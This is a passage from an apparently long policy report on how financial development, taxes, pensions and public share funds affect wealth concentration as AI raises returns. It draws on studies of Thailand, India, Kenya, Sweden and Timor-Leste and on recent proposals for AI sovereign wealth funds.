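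Income inequality rises for 24 years and then drops when the poorer family joins, a pattern economists call an inverted U. Wealth inequality rises and stays high, because both families now earn 6% and the richer one keeps its lead. Most tests of the model use income data, so they could show inequality falling even if wealth remained just as concentrated.

In Townsend and Ueda's full model, outsiders catch up a little. They save a larger share of their wealth than members do because they are preparing to pay the fee to join, and they take bigger risks as they approach the threshold. Very poor families behave almost as if they would never join.

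AI could make the early lead larger. If only members could own AI assets, and these raised members' growth to 8% a year, the richer family would be 13.5 times as wealthy by the time the poorer one joined, instead of 8.6 times. The higher return would also encourage the poorer family to join sooner, which would limit the gap.

### Thailand's boom

Townsend and Ueda tested the model on Thailand from 1976 to 1996, when the economy grew fast, finance spread and inequality rose before falling. They set the entry cost to match a household survey in which 6% of Thais had access to the financial system in 1976. On average, the simulated economy closely followed the actual rise in participation and inequality, but it grew more slowly than Thailand did.

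Of 1,000 simulations of the model, the one closest to the data matched growth reasonably well but missed the jump in financial participation in the mid-1980s and the fall in inequality in the 1990s. A formal test rejected the model at its main settings. Thailand therefore supports the first half of the model's account better than the second. Inequality eventually fell there, but something other than the spread of finance may have caused it.

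### Comparing wealth across countries

Only a few studies compare wealth inequality across many countries. Hasan and colleagues tested 37 possible explanations, mostly measured before 2010, for the wealth Gini of 73 countries, averaged over 2010–2016. With so many explanations and so few countries, the result of a single regression would depend on which explanations it included. The researchers therefore ran regressions on many combinations and gave more weight to those that fitted the data better, a method called Bayesian model averaging. The method also gives the probability that each explanation belongs in the best model.

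Access to banks and bank efficiency each had a probability of almost 100%, and the size of stock and bond markets had a probability of 77%. The estimates appear to be in standard deviations, which measure the typical difference between countries. If so, a country with one standard deviation more access to banks has a wealth Gini about 2.5 points lower on a 100-point scale. The same increase in bank efficiency lowers it by 2.2 points, and the same increase in market size raises it by 2.2. Hasan and colleagues think larger markets raise inequality because the rich own most of the shares. Together, the three effects lowered wealth inequality in every country, with the smallest reduction in the United States.

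Depth and access are hard to separate because they usually go together. In this sample, the depth of the banking system and access to it have a correlation of 0.73. The estimates therefore depend heavily on the few countries where one is high and the other low.

Other studies look for a point at which the effect of finance reverses. *Nonlinearity in the nexus between financial development and wealth inequality* (2025) finds, in a panel of countries, that finance first raises the share of wealth held at the top and lowers the share of the poorest half, then does the opposite beyond a threshold. The inverted U therefore appears in wealth itself. Part of the effect works through entrepreneurship.

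Two similar studies disagree about finance's average effect on wealth inequality. Kim, Lin and Liu (2025), in *Population Aging and the Nexus Between Financial Development and Wealth Inequality*, found that finance generally reduces it, although the effect can reverse in countries with many old people. *The distributional consequences of trade openness on financial development* (2025) reports that finance generally increases both income and wealth inequality, except in countries that are very open to trade. If the true relationship is a curve, the average depends on how many sampled countries are on each side of the peak. Even so, the disagreement makes it risky to predict the effect in any one country from these studies.

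### Comparing incomes

Income data cover more countries and years. Chisadza and Biyase's *Financial Development and Income Inequality* covers 148 countries from 1980 to 2019, using the Gini of income after taxes and benefits. They compared each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed traits such as geography. They measured finance with an IMF index that combines depth, access and efficiency.

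Altunbaş and Thornton's *Finance and income inequality revisited* uses the same index for 121 countries from 1980 to 2015, but with the Gini of income before taxes. The table shows how many points the Gini changes when the index, which runs from 0 to 100, rises by 10 points (first column) or by one standard deviation, about 20 points in the whole sample (second column).

| Country group | Chisadza and Biyase | Altunbaş and Thornton |
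|---|---|---|
| Poorest | −2.0 | up to +1.2 |
| Middle | −0.8 | up to −0.95 |
| Richest | no clear effect | up to +1.95 |

Both studies found that finance reduces inequality in the middle group, but they found opposite effects in the poorest. The tax difference probably explains little of that disagreement, because taxes and benefits change incomes less in poor countries. The studies also group countries differently, and Altunbaş and Thornton averaged their data over five-year periods. Under a method that lets the effect differ between countries, Chisadza and Biyase's results shrink to −1.2 points in the poorest group and −0.35 in the middle one.

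Chisadza and Biyase concluded that banking reduces inequality in emerging and least developed countries, while stock markets increase it in the least developed ones. The evidence for banking is stronger. A 10-point rise in the index for banks and similar institutions lowers the Gini by about 1.1 points in emerging countries and 1.3 in the least developed. They found no clear effect for stock and bond markets as a whole in the least developed countries. The increase comes from one component, market access, where a 10-point rise adds 2.1 points to the Gini.

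"Market access" in the IMF index combines the number of companies that issue debt with the share of stock market value outside the ten largest companies. It doesn't measure how many households can buy shares. The result therefore suggests that inequality rises in very poor countries when more companies can raise money on the markets, perhaps because only wealthy people buy what they issue. In emerging countries, the same change lowers inequality by 0.4 points.

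Chisadza and Biyase also tested whether the relationship between finance and inequality is curved. In emerging countries they found the inverted U, with inequality peaking at an estimated index of about 23. In the least developed countries they found a U shape, with finance lowering inequality up to an index of about 17 and raising it after that. The original model predicts only the inverted U.

*The Nonlinear Effect of Financial Development on Income Inequality* (Li and Giannikos, 2025) found that, across 130 countries, inequality falls and then rises as finance develops. The turning point is a financial development level of 34 with one statistical method and 60 with another, and the pattern disappears when poor, middle-income and rich countries are analyzed separately. The paper found no effect of financial development on the share of income going to the richest tenth.

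Angelopoulos and Koimisis (2025), in *Stock Market Concentration and the Distributional Impact of Financialization*, found a similar result for 46 countries between 1989 and 2016. More developed finance was associated with a lower Gini but had no clear connection with the income shares of the top 1%, the top 10% or the poorest half. Neither study gives evidence that better finance changes incomes at the top, where most wealth is held.

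They did find a link between top incomes and how concentrated the stock market is. On average, the ten largest companies made up 49% of a country's market. When that figure grew, the income shares of the top 1% and the top 10% tended to rise in later years, and the share of the poorest half tended to fall. The effect is small, but it could matter in places such as Taiwan, where AI has made one company a very large part of the market.

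### What these comparisons can't settle

Inequality may affect finance as much as finance affects inequality. A rich elite can lobby for banks that serve it, and banks open more branches in countries with a large middle class because they have more customers there. Hasan and colleagues tried to remove this reverse effect by using only the differences in finance that two outside factors could predict. These were an index of financial liberalisation and the genetic distance between a country's population and that of the United States. After this correction, the estimated effect of access fell by half, and the estimated probability that access matters dropped from almost 100% to 45%, partly because the second method gives lower probabilities to the leading explanations. The estimated effect of market size fell only slightly. Genetic distance is a doubtful tool because it may be related to inequality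 in other ways, for example through colonial history.

The wealth data are also weak. Hasan and colleagues used data from the bank Credit Suisse, which had direct information on how wealth is distributed in only 31 countries. For the others, researchers estimated it from the distribution of income and added billionaires from the Forbes list. Much of the evidence on wealth in poorer countries is therefore based on income data.

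Townsend and Ueda raised a deeper objection by running the usual regressions on artificial data from their model, in which they knew exactly how finance affected growth and inequality. They sometimes got the results typical of the literature, but these were weak and changed with the years and control variables they chose. The two families in the earlier example show why. A study of the first 20 years would find that income inequality rises as the bank's business grows, while a study of years 20 to 30 would find that inequality falls, even though the bank has the same effect on its members throughout.

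The latest of these samples ends in 2019, before generative AI spread. Hasan and colleagues included a general measure of technological progress and found only a 6% chance that it belonged in the best model. But AI may reward shareholders more than older technologies did.

### Bank branches in India and mobile money in Kenya

Government rules and uneven expansion sometimes bring finance to some places before others for reasons unrelated to their growth rates. These cases give better evidence of cause and effect.

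From 1977 to 1990, a bank in India that wanted to open a branch in a place that already had one also had to open four in places that had none. Burgess and Pande (2005), in *Do Rural Banks Matter?*, showed that the rule led banks to open relatively more rural branches in states that had started with fewer banks, and that the reverse was true before and after those years. They used these changes to separate the effect of the branches from other trends. The programme reduced rural poverty and raised output outside farming, but it was expensive because many borrowers did not repay their loans.

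Thai banks also spread into the countryside after deregulation. Ji, Teng and Townsend modelled this expansion in *Dynamic Bank Expansion, Spatial Growth, Financial Access, and Inequality*, using estimates of what happened locally when a branch opened. Loans and deposits cost more the further a customer is from a branch, so distance works like an entry fee. The model reproduces the regional patterns in financial access, inequality and occupations.

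Kenyans pay cash into M-PESA, the country's main mobile money service, through local agents. Suri and Jack (2016), in *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money*, compared households according to how many agents had opened nearby. They estimated that M-PESA had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of all Kenyan households, out of poverty. Families saved more and coped better with emergencies, and many women moved from farming into business.

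These benefits matter a great deal to recipients but hardly change the top wealth share. If the poorest half of the world doubled their wealth and nobody else's changed, the top tenth's share would fall only from 75% to 73.5%. A lasting effect on concentration would require many families to build up substantial assets, and in the microcredit experiment in Hyderabad, only a minority of borrowers did.

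### Sweden and its pensions

Sweden has deep financial markets and almost universal access to finance, and its incomes are among the more equal in Angelopoulos and Koimisis's sample. Yet Credit Suisse's estimates for around 2020 put its wealth Gini above 0.85, close to Brazil's. Good access to finance evidently does not guarantee an equal distribution of wealth.

Public pensions are part of the explanation. A worker who expects a good pension has less reason to save, and the official figures don't count the pension as wealth. If the richest tenth of a country own $1.5 million each on average and everyone else averages $50,000, the richest tenth hold 77% of measured wealth. Counting a public pension worth $200,000 for every person lowers that share to 43%. Hasan and colleagues mention a comparison of Germany and the United States that found lower wealth inequality when researchers counted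 pensions.

A pension right is less useful than other wealth in some respects, because its owner can't sell it, borrow against it or leave it to children, and a future government could cut it. It also responds differently to AI than other wealth does. In Sweden, workers and employers together pay 18.5% of pensionable pay into the public system. Of this, 16 points pay today's pensioners, and in return workers earn rights that grow roughly with average wages, so the rights would grow more slowly if AI held down wages. The other 2.5 points go into investment funds. The default fund holds mostly shares from around the world, so it gives even workers who have never bought a share a small stake in the world's AI companies.

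Omitting pensions may distort the country comparisons. Many countries with large public pensions also have large stock markets. If pensions lead ordinary people to save less, a regression that omits pensions could wrongly attribute the resulting inequality to the stock market. The same Gini also means different things in different countries. In a country where most workers are informal and have no pension, a family with no measured wealth usually has nothing to fall back on.

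### Could AI make finance cheaper?

The economist Ricardo Hausmann (2025) thinks AI could bring outside investors to small firms. In *Will AI democratise access to equity financing?*, he argues that most countries have developed their banks and neglected equity, which is money that investors provide in return for part of a company. Banks lend in proportion to the equity a firm already has. A small firm gets its equity from family, friends and past profits, so it can grow only as fast as those allow.

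Outside equity is scarce because shareholders are paid last and can't easily check what a small company tells them. Disclosure, audits and legal work often cost more than a small firm would gain from raising equity. Hausmann expects AI to cross-check invoices, bank statements, tax filings and payroll continuously, and to review contracts in minutes. "AI underwriters" could then bring dozens of small companies to market every week, and automated advisers could build portfolios of their shares for ordinary savers.

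Lower fixed costs help small firms most. Suppose a firm raises $1 million, and the legal and audit work costs $300,000 however much it raises. The business receives $700,000 and has to earn 14.3% a year on it to give investors 10%. If AI cut the cost by half, the business would need to earn 11.8%, and if it cut the cost by 90%, 10.3%. Hausmann calls savings of 50–90% transformative, but he presents them as a hypothetical and gives no measurements.

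Hausmann's plan also requires governments to simplify listing rules, create open standards for company data and protect firms that use AI verification from some legal claims. He also wants public development banks to absorb the first losses of funds that invest in small companies. Many small firms in poorer countries keep no digital records to check, and dishonest owners can use AI to forge records. Hausmann accepts that some fraud will get through, and argues that AI only has to do better than the present system.

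Whether cheaper equity slows concentration depends on who gains from it. Suppose an owner has $100,000 and her business could earn 25% on up to $300,000. With only her own money, she earns $25,000 a year. If investors put in $200,000 and receive 12%, the business earns $75,000, of which the investors get $24,000 and she keeps $51,000. She gains $26,000, and the investors gain $14,000 over the $10,000 they would have earned from a bank deposit at 5%. If she started outside the richest tenth, the deal probably makes wealth more equal, even if all the investors are rich. But if the investors are rich and the only firms that find investors belong to rich families, all the gains go to the rich.

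The least developed countries may be closer to the second case. Hausmann wants, roughly, more companies to raise money on the markets. In Chisadza and Biyase's data, this was associated with higher inequality in those countries. Few of them have an active stock market, so the estimate rests on a small number of countries. It still suggests that automated advisers and pension funds, which would let ordinary savers invest, are as important to Hausmann's plan as the AI underwriters.

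### Which kind of shallowness matters

A shallow market speeds up concentration when only the rich can buy AI assets, but slows concentration among residents when the rich can't buy them either. The landed economy, one of the three invented economies, illustrates this. As before, its richest tenth start with 60% of wealth, and AI raises the return on exposed assets by 5 points a year for ten years.

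| Change in the landed economy | Exposure share, top tenth | Exposure share, the rest | Top share after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% | 61.2% |
| Everyone gets a bank account | 10% | 0% | 61.2% |
| The rich can buy AI shares freely | 40% | 0% | 64.7% |
| Everyone can buy AI shares | 40% | 20% | 62.4% |
| A pension fund buys AI shares for ordinary savers only | 10% | 10% | 60.0% |

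Opening the market to the rich alone is the worst option for equality. Opening it to everyone is better, but the top share is still higher than with no reform, because the rich put a larger fraction of their wealth into stocks. Everyone is also wealthier than in the closed economy, so a government might reasonably accept the higher top share. Only the pension fund stops AI from raising the top share, because it exposes the same fraction of each group's wealth to AI returns.

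When few businesses can get credit, wealth can concentrate faster even if nobody in the country owns AI shares, mainly where using AI requires a large upfront payment. A lack of insurance and safe places to save has little effect on the largest fortunes.

The evidence fits these conclusions only loosely. Hasan and colleagues found that wealth is more unequal where financial markets are larger and less unequal where access to finance is wider, which is consistent with the table. But they measured access by bank branches and cash machines, which are irrelevant to AI profits according to the table. Their result on access therefore probably reflects cheaper loans and safer savings more than share ownership.

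The order of reforms has lasting effects. In a twenty-year AI boom, the top share in the landed economy reaches 66.9% if the rich can buy AI shares from the start and everyone else only ten years later, compared with 64.7% if everyone can buy from the start. The late savers then earn the same return on their shares as the rich, but they don't make up for the ten years they missed.

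## Taxes and shared ownership

Governments can slow the concentration of wealth by taxing the largest fortunes or by giving everyone else a share in the assets that gain from AI. In the formula for the top share, a tax on investment returns reduces the rise in the return, a yearly wealth tax subtracts directly from the growth rate of rich people's wealth, and shared ownership raises everyone else's exposure share.

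The table applies these measures to the offshore economy, the invented country where the richest tenth keep 40% of their wealth in AI-exposed assets abroad and everyone else keeps 2%. AI again adds 5 percentage points a year to the return on these assets for ten years. The government spends all the tax revenue on public services, which don't count as household wealth.

| Measure | Added to ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) each year | Top share after ten years |
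|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 64.5% |
| 15% tax on the extra return | 0.016 | 63.8% |
| The same tax, but the rich declare only half of their AI assets | 0.018 | 64.2% |
| 15% tax on bank interest only | 0.021 | 64.9% |
| 1% yearly tax on the wealth of the top tenth | 0.009 | 62.1% |
| Everyone else's exposure share rises to 12% | 0.014 | 63.3% |

The tax on bank interest increases wealth concentration. This result assumes that deposits pay 5% interest and make up 30% of ordinary households' wealth but only 5% of the wealth of the rich. A country with a weak tax office can easily end up with such a tax, because local banks can deduct it before paying the interest, while nobody reports what a family earns on assets in London. The wealth tax has the largest effect. With household wealth at four times national income, it would raise 2.4% of national income. It is also the hardest to collect,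 since officials would have to value land, family firms and foreign accounts every year.

Owners who can't borrow expand out of profits, so a tax on profits slows them more than it slows owners with bank loans. An owner who earns 60% a year on extra capital, as the Sri Lankan shopkeepers did, and reinvests everything has 6.6 times as much capital after four years. A 15% tax on profits reduces that to 5.2 times. Exempting small businesses would avoid this slowdown and lose little revenue.

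### The British tax simulation

Rockall and colleagues have produced the most detailed estimate of what a capital tax would do in an economy with AI. They used the version of their British model in which firms choose how much AI to adopt, added a 15% tax on capital, and divided the revenue equally among all households. They ran the same simulation for the earlier wave of routine automation.

| Effect of the tax | Routine automation | AI |
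|---|---|---|
| Wealth Gini | −2.1 points | −3.7 points |
| Wage Gini, before the payments | −0.3 points | +0.7 points |
| Wage Gini, including the payments | −3.8 points | −3.4 points |
| Average wage | −8.7% | −11.8% |
| Output | −15.5% | −26.9% |

The poorest households gain because the payment is worth more to them than the wages they lose, but the average worker is much worse off. Without the tax, AI raises output by 20.7%. With the tax, output is 26.9% below that level, which makes the economy about 12% smaller than before AI.

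The tax lowers output in three ways. Machines become more expensive relative to workers, so firms give some tasks back to people, who do them at a higher cost. Firms that still adopt AI buy less of it, or less powerful models. Firms that would never have adopted AI cut back on ordinary equipment. The loss is larger for AI than for routine automation because firms in this version of the model adopt so much more AI. Wages before the payments become less equal because the tax discourages AI mostly in well-paid occupations, where it would otherwise have pushed pay down.

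The design of the tax probably matters as much as its rate. The tax applies to the full rental price of capital, which has to cover wear and obsolescence as well as the owner's return. With the American figures used earlier, a 6.5% return and 5% depreciation, a 15% tax on the rental price comes to 1.7 points a year, more than a quarter of the return. For a chip that loses 30% of its value each year and has to earn 33%, the tax would be 5 points, more than the owner's return of 3 points. A tax that let firms deduct depreciation first would discourage far less investment.

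Even so, a 26.9% loss of output is hard to explain. In a textbook economy with a capital share of 40%, where savers require a fixed return, making capital 15% more expensive lowers output by about 9%. The other two thirds of the loss would have to come mainly from firms adopting less AI, yet the capital share in the simulation falls by only 1.6 percentage points. The simulation is good evidence that taxing AI equipment can be costly, but much weaker evidence of how large the loss would be.

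The model also assumes a closed economy with its own AI capital. A Kenyan bank that rents its AI from California uses almost no local capital, so a Kenyan tax on capital would fall on its cash machines but not on the data centre. The tax would also give local firms a reason to import AI services instead of building them.

Rockall and colleagues expect a wealth tax to discourage adoption in a similar way, but it takes the same share of an asset's value however much the asset earns. A 1% wealth tax takes a tenth of the income from shares that earn 10% and half of the income from land that earns 2%. This may be an advantage in a country whose rich own idle land, since owners would have to use the land better or sell it. However, the tax falls lightly on the most profitable AI companies.

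### Capital that can leave

Trammell and Patel believe that once machines can do all work, only a steep tax on capital would keep inequality from becoming extreme. They also expect the tax to be harder to collect than it is now. People care much more about where they live than where their money is, so when one country raises its tax on capital, investors move their money out faster than workers would leave.

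They give three reasons why automation would speed this up. The most immediate is that investors can put new money elsewhere and let old machines wear out, so they rarely need to ship machines abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax. If capital earns 5% and hardly wears out, the investor has to reinvest only in the other country for roughly a decade to have twice as much there. If the capital is AI hardware that loses 20% of its value a year and earns 10% on top of that, the same shift takes about fifteen months.

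The other two reasons are further in the future. Factories now have to be near workers with the right skills, but robots would remove that need. New technology might also let companies put a lot of equipment in international waters or in space, where no country can tax it.

Countries could stop capital from moving to tax havens by agreeing on a common tax, but Trammell and Patel think that agreement may get harder. Tax havens have small economies today because their populations are small, so larger countries can easily punish them. If capital alone produced growth, a haven that attracted enough of it could outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

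Once data centres and factories no longer need many local workers, a poor country would gain little from becoming a tax haven with a zero rate, because tax would be most of what it could earn from hosting them.

Trammell and Patel favour taxing land and minerals more because they can't be moved abroad, although all natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, which limits the revenue. Such a tax has another advantage for developing countries, because foreigners own many of their resources (about half in South Africa) and would pay part of it. Trammell and Patel also favour taxing large inheritances. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent had they lived longer, so an inheritance tax reduces saving by less than a yearly tax would.

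### What a weak tax office can collect

According to the OECD, tax revenue in 2023 averaged about 34% of GDP in its mostly rich member countries, 21% in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 16% in Africa. The tax in the British simulation would raise 5.6% of GDP, more than a third of what the average African government collects in tax, and no tax office could raise that much from a single new tax on assets it can't see.

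The global minimum tax was meant to help countries tax profits that companies can move across borders. More than 130 governments agreed in 2021 that multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. If Vietnam taxes a Korean company's factory at 5%, Vietnam can collect the missing 10 points through a domestic top-up tax. If Vietnam doesn't, South Korea can. In January 2026 the governments agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the rules that let other countries collect the difference, but they left domestic top-up taxes in place. A developing country that gives an American cloud company a tax break therefore recovers the money only if it has its own top-up tax. Vietnam, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa have passed one.

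The minimum tax covers only profit a company records in the country. In the Nairobi bank example, the American model company makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar the whole chain earns, and it may record none of that profit in Kenya. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), a list of ideas the company does not necessarily endorse, includes a proposal by the tax scholar David Gamage to divide a multinational's profits by where its customers are. If Kenya could tax the 20 cents at 30%, it would collect 6 cents.

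The same list includes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for, which the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest studying. A tax on sales is much easier to collect than a tax on profits, because the payment crosses the border through a bank. At 16%, Kenya's standard rate of value-added tax, the $1.05 that the reseller sends to California would yield 17 cents. But the model company could keep its price unchanged, leaving the bank and its customers to pay the tax. Countries are negotiating a UN tax convention, due in 2027, that is meant to cover cross-border services. Until then, a sales tax is probably the most that a weak tax office can charge foreign owners of AI, and it does not apply to AI shares that residents own abroad.

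### A public fund that buys shares abroad

A government can give its citizens a stake in AI without a local stock market. Its finance ministry can convert export revenue into dollars and buy shares in companies around the world through a bank in New York or London. Citizens don't need a broker or a bank account. They can receive their part of the returns as a yearly payment, a pension right or public services.

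Alaska's Permanent Fund is the best-known example of yearly payments. According to Fortune (2026), it has saved the state's surplus oil revenue since 1976, holds $91 billion, and has paid residents a dividend since 1982. The dividend peaked at more than $3,200 in 2022 and is $1,200 in 2026. Families that spend such payments live better but don't accumulate wealth, so a fund slows concentration only to the extent that it keeps growing on their behalf. Official estimates of top wealth shares wouldn't reflect that growth, because wealth surveys count only what households own, not what the state holds for them.

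In the offshore economy, the fund has to raise the exposure share of the poorer 90% from 2% to 12% to lower the top share from 64.5% to 63.3%. Suppose national income is $100 billion and household wealth is $400 billion, of which the poorer 90% own $160 billion. Raising their exposure share by ten points takes $16 billion of AI-exposed assets. Because the richest tenth also own a tenth of the fund, the fund needs about $18 billion of these assets. If only half of its shares gain from AI, it must hold about $36 billion in total, more than a third of a year's national income.

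Few poor countries without oil or minerals could save that much in time. If the government put aside 1% of national income every year and earned 5% on it, the fund would average about 5% of national income over the decade, and its gains from AI would lower the final top share from 64.5% to 64.3%. Who pays into the fund matters more. If the richest tenth paid that 1% and everyone owned the fund equally, the contributions alone would lower the top share to about 62.3%.

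The fund also faces the same risks as any shareholder. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) reports that a handful of large technology companies account for more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of American shares. A fund that bought the index would therefore already have a large investment in AI. The paper also notes that canal and railway booms often ended in crashes, even though the technology changed the world. A crash would be especially painful for a poor country, because its exports and foreign loans might shrink at the same time and force the government to sell its shares when prices are low.

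For some countries, shares in AI companies would work as insurance. The Philippines, for example, earns a lot from call centres, which will lose business if AI gets much better. AI companies' shares would then rise in value, whereas shares in Philippine companies might fall.

A shortage of dollars limits foreign share purchases more than risk does. A country that struggles to pay for imported fuel and medicine can't easily send a billion dollars abroad to buy shares. Borrowing the money rarely solves this. If foreign lenders charge the government 9% and the shares return 7%, the country loses $20 million a year on every billion dollars it borrows for the fund.

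### Timor-Leste's oil money

Timor-Leste, a country of about 1.4 million people, has run such a fund since 2005. The state pays its oil and gas revenue into the Petroleum Fund, which invests almost all of it abroad and holds about $18 billion, or roughly $13,000 per person. Since the mid-2010s the fund has kept between a quarter and two fifths of its money in foreign shares, so even citizens who own no shares themselves have an indirect stake in the large American technology companies. The country earned its oil revenue in dollars and uses the dollar as its currency, so it avoided the foreign-exchange problem.

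The fund has invested well, but its spending record is much worse. The law sets the sustainable withdrawal at 3% of the country's petroleum wealth a year, but parliament can approve more and has done so in most years. In 2019 the government used $650 million from the fund to buy into Greater Sunrise, an undeveloped offshore gas field. The fund has little new oil revenue coming in, and forecasts show it running out in the 2030s if spending continues at this pace, which may leave nothing for the young people who most need a share of AI profits.

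Yet saving more would also have left the country less to spend at home. Almost half of its young children were stunted in a 2020 survey, and money spent well on food, water and schools might have earned a higher return than shares. The Sri Lankan grants also suggest this. But spending well is difficult. A global index fund needs little judgment and is easy to audit, while a domestic project gives ministers contracts to hand out. In one extreme case, American prosecutors say that officials and their associates stole more than $4.5 billion from 1MDB, Malaysia's state investment company. A foreign share fund makes most sense for money that a government can't yet spend well at home.

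### Pension and index funds

Families can also pool their own savings in an index fund, which buys a little of every company in a market. This would have solved the small Indian investors' main problem, which was owning shares in only one or two companies. Families' gains depend heavily on fees. If shares return 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $4,080 in thirty years with a 0.2% yearly fee, and to about $2,430 with a 2% fee. In the offshore economy, a 2% fee on the extra 10 points of exposure would leave the top share at 63.8% instead of 63.3%.

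Funded pensions reach people who would never choose an investment fund themselves, but where few workers have a formal employer, they mainly raise the exposure share of the urban middle class. Many pension funds also hold no foreign shares. South Africa lets pension funds keep up to 45% of their money abroad, while Nigerian pension funds have about three fifths of theirs in Nigerian government bonds. A Nigerian teacher's pension therefore earns mostly government interest and practically nothing from AI. Raising the limit on foreign assets would change that without a new institution, but the government would have to find other lenders, probably at a higher interest rate.

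Trammell and Patel suggest ways to open private companies to small savers. Governments could make it easier for fast-growing companies to list their shares, or tax listed and private companies at different rates. They could also let banks invest deposits more freely, with stronger deposit insurance. This last idea suits rich countries better. If banks in a poor country put insured deposits into AI companies and the shares crashed, the government would have to repay depositors when it could least afford to.

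### Who has proposed a public stake

The largest proposal comes from the American senator Bernie Sanders. On 18 June 2026 he introduced a bill to create a sovereign wealth fund through a one-time tax of half of the shares of the country's biggest AI companies (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). According to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales, including companies that reach that size later. A seven-person commission would run the fund and vote its shares. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, partly as direct payments, which Sanders estimates would start at more than $1,000 a person. Companies that moved abroad would still owe the tax if they continued to be managed from the United States or if most of their shareholders stayed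 the same.

If AI shares fell, the fund would lose the same percentage as every other shareholder, and its payments would shrink. The summary also says that companies, not the government, would bear the losses, but that is true only in the sense that taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional. A Hoover Institution essay points out that Norway built its fund from oil revenue and Canada's pension fund invests contributions from workers and employers, whereas Sanders would start by transferring private property.

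The companies and the White House have discussed far smaller stakes. OpenAI wants a "Public Wealth Fund" for every citizen, which would hold AI companies and other long-term assets, according to The Decoder. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that the leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to American public funds. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes a donated stake of 1% to 5%, with no taxpayer money involved. President Trump has talked about voluntary stakes, and Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that owning them would give the government a reason to help the companies grow.

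If half of the companies is worth $7 trillion, the whole is worth $14 trillion. At Sanders's payout rate of 5% a year, a 50% stake would pay each American about $1,000 a year, a 5% stake about $100, and a 1% stake about $20.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that at 5% unemployment the government should let existing savings accounts, which can hold only index funds, also hold stakes in AI companies. It considers sovereign wealth funds and basic income only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. Emma Rockall, whose simulation found the capital tax so costly, and two others have proposed a British "AI Bond" through which the public would invest in AI and share the returns. The British government's own £500 million AI fund, launched in 2026, is meant instead to support domestic start-ups and reduce dependence on foreign AI.

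As published, none of the American plans would pay anything to people abroad. OpenAI writes in its paper that the solutions must ultimately be global, and Anthropic also describes its principles as global, but neither has set aside a stake for other countries. Sharing Sanders's fund with the whole world would give each person about $43 a year.

Foreign shareholders would, however, help to pay for it. The bill would take shares from all owners in proportion, so a pension fund in Johannesburg or a state fund in Dili would lose half of its stake in every company the law covers. If all the AI-exposed assets in the offshore economy were shares in such companies, the richest tenth would lose 20% of their wealth and everyone else 1%. The richest tenth's share of wealth would drop at once from 60% to 54.8%, far more than any measure in the table achieves in ten years, but the country would lose 12%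 of its wealth to Americans. A developing country that took the advice to buy AI shares abroad would risk losses from this kind of law as well as from the market.

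## Whether AI rules keep support when gains concentrate

Taxes and public funds slow the concentration of wealth only while governments maintain them, and the same is true of rules on AI. Rules are politically sustainable if they stay in force, officials enforce them and the public accepts them, even when governments change. A rule can meet one of these conditions and fail another. According to OECD figures cited in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026), 83% of the organisation's mostly rich members have a body responsible for the public sector's use of AI, but only 39% require a risk assessment before a system goes into use.

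National and regional laws, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and the AI law that Vietnam passed in December 2025, bind companies that sell or use AI in one territory. International agreements would instead commit governments to common safety tests, incident reports or limits on the most powerful models. These agreements need developing countries to take part, because a company or criminal could otherwise run a restricted model from a country outside the agreement.

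Concentrated gains could weaken these rules in several ways. Rich owners might block them or shape them to their advantage. Workers who lose out might turn against the technology or the government. Governments whose citizens own no AI assets might see little reason to enforce rules that other countries wrote. The evidence on each possibility comes mostly from older technologies and other kinds of rules. No published study seems to have traced how gains on AI assets affect support for AI rules, in a rich country or a poor one.

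### Why the rich might accept democracy

AI rules are more likely to last if the country keeps holding elections. In *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003), the political scientist Carles Boix argued that the rich tolerate democracy when it costs them little, which is more likely when incomes are fairly equal. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed a similar idea in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006).

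In a simplified version of their model, a fraction δ of the population is rich and receives a share θ (theta) of national income. The government taxes all incomes at one rate and divides the revenue equally. The tax also wastes some income, here half the square of the rate, so a 20% tax wastes 2% of national income. A poor voter gains from a higher rate until the extra waste cancels out the extra transfer, which gives a favourite rate of

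(θ − δ) ÷ (1 − δ)

If the richest tenth receive 40% of income, the poor majority wants a tax of 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or 33%. The table shows how much the tax costs the rich after they receive their equal share of the revenue. The last column assumes that the government can't set the tax above 15% because the rich would move their money abroad.

| Richest tenth's share of income | Tax the majority wants | Cost to the rich, % of their income | Cost if the tax can't exceed 15% |
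|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33% | 26% | 12% |
| 50% | 44% | 38% | 12% |
| 60% | 56% | 49% | 13% |

When inequality rises, democracy costs the rich more, so they have more reason to resist it or back a coup. Acemoglu and Robinson add that very equal countries may also stay undemocratic because the poor have little reason to revolt, so democracy is most likely to emerge at intermediate levels of inequality.

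Boix pointed out that the rich have less to fear from democracy when they can move their wealth abroad. Shares in foreign AI companies are easier to move than farmland. A country whose elite holds such shares might therefore keep its elections, but its voters could gain much less from them.

Acemoglu and Robinson also explain why promises made under pressure tend not to last. A frightened elite may offer the poor higher spending, but it can withdraw the offer once the unrest ends. Extending the vote makes the promise credible because it changes who makes later decisions. AI companies that volunteer to share profits or submit to outside tests while the public is alarmed can also withdraw their offers once the alarm fades. A law with its own regulator and budget is harder to repeal than a company's pledge is to withdraw.

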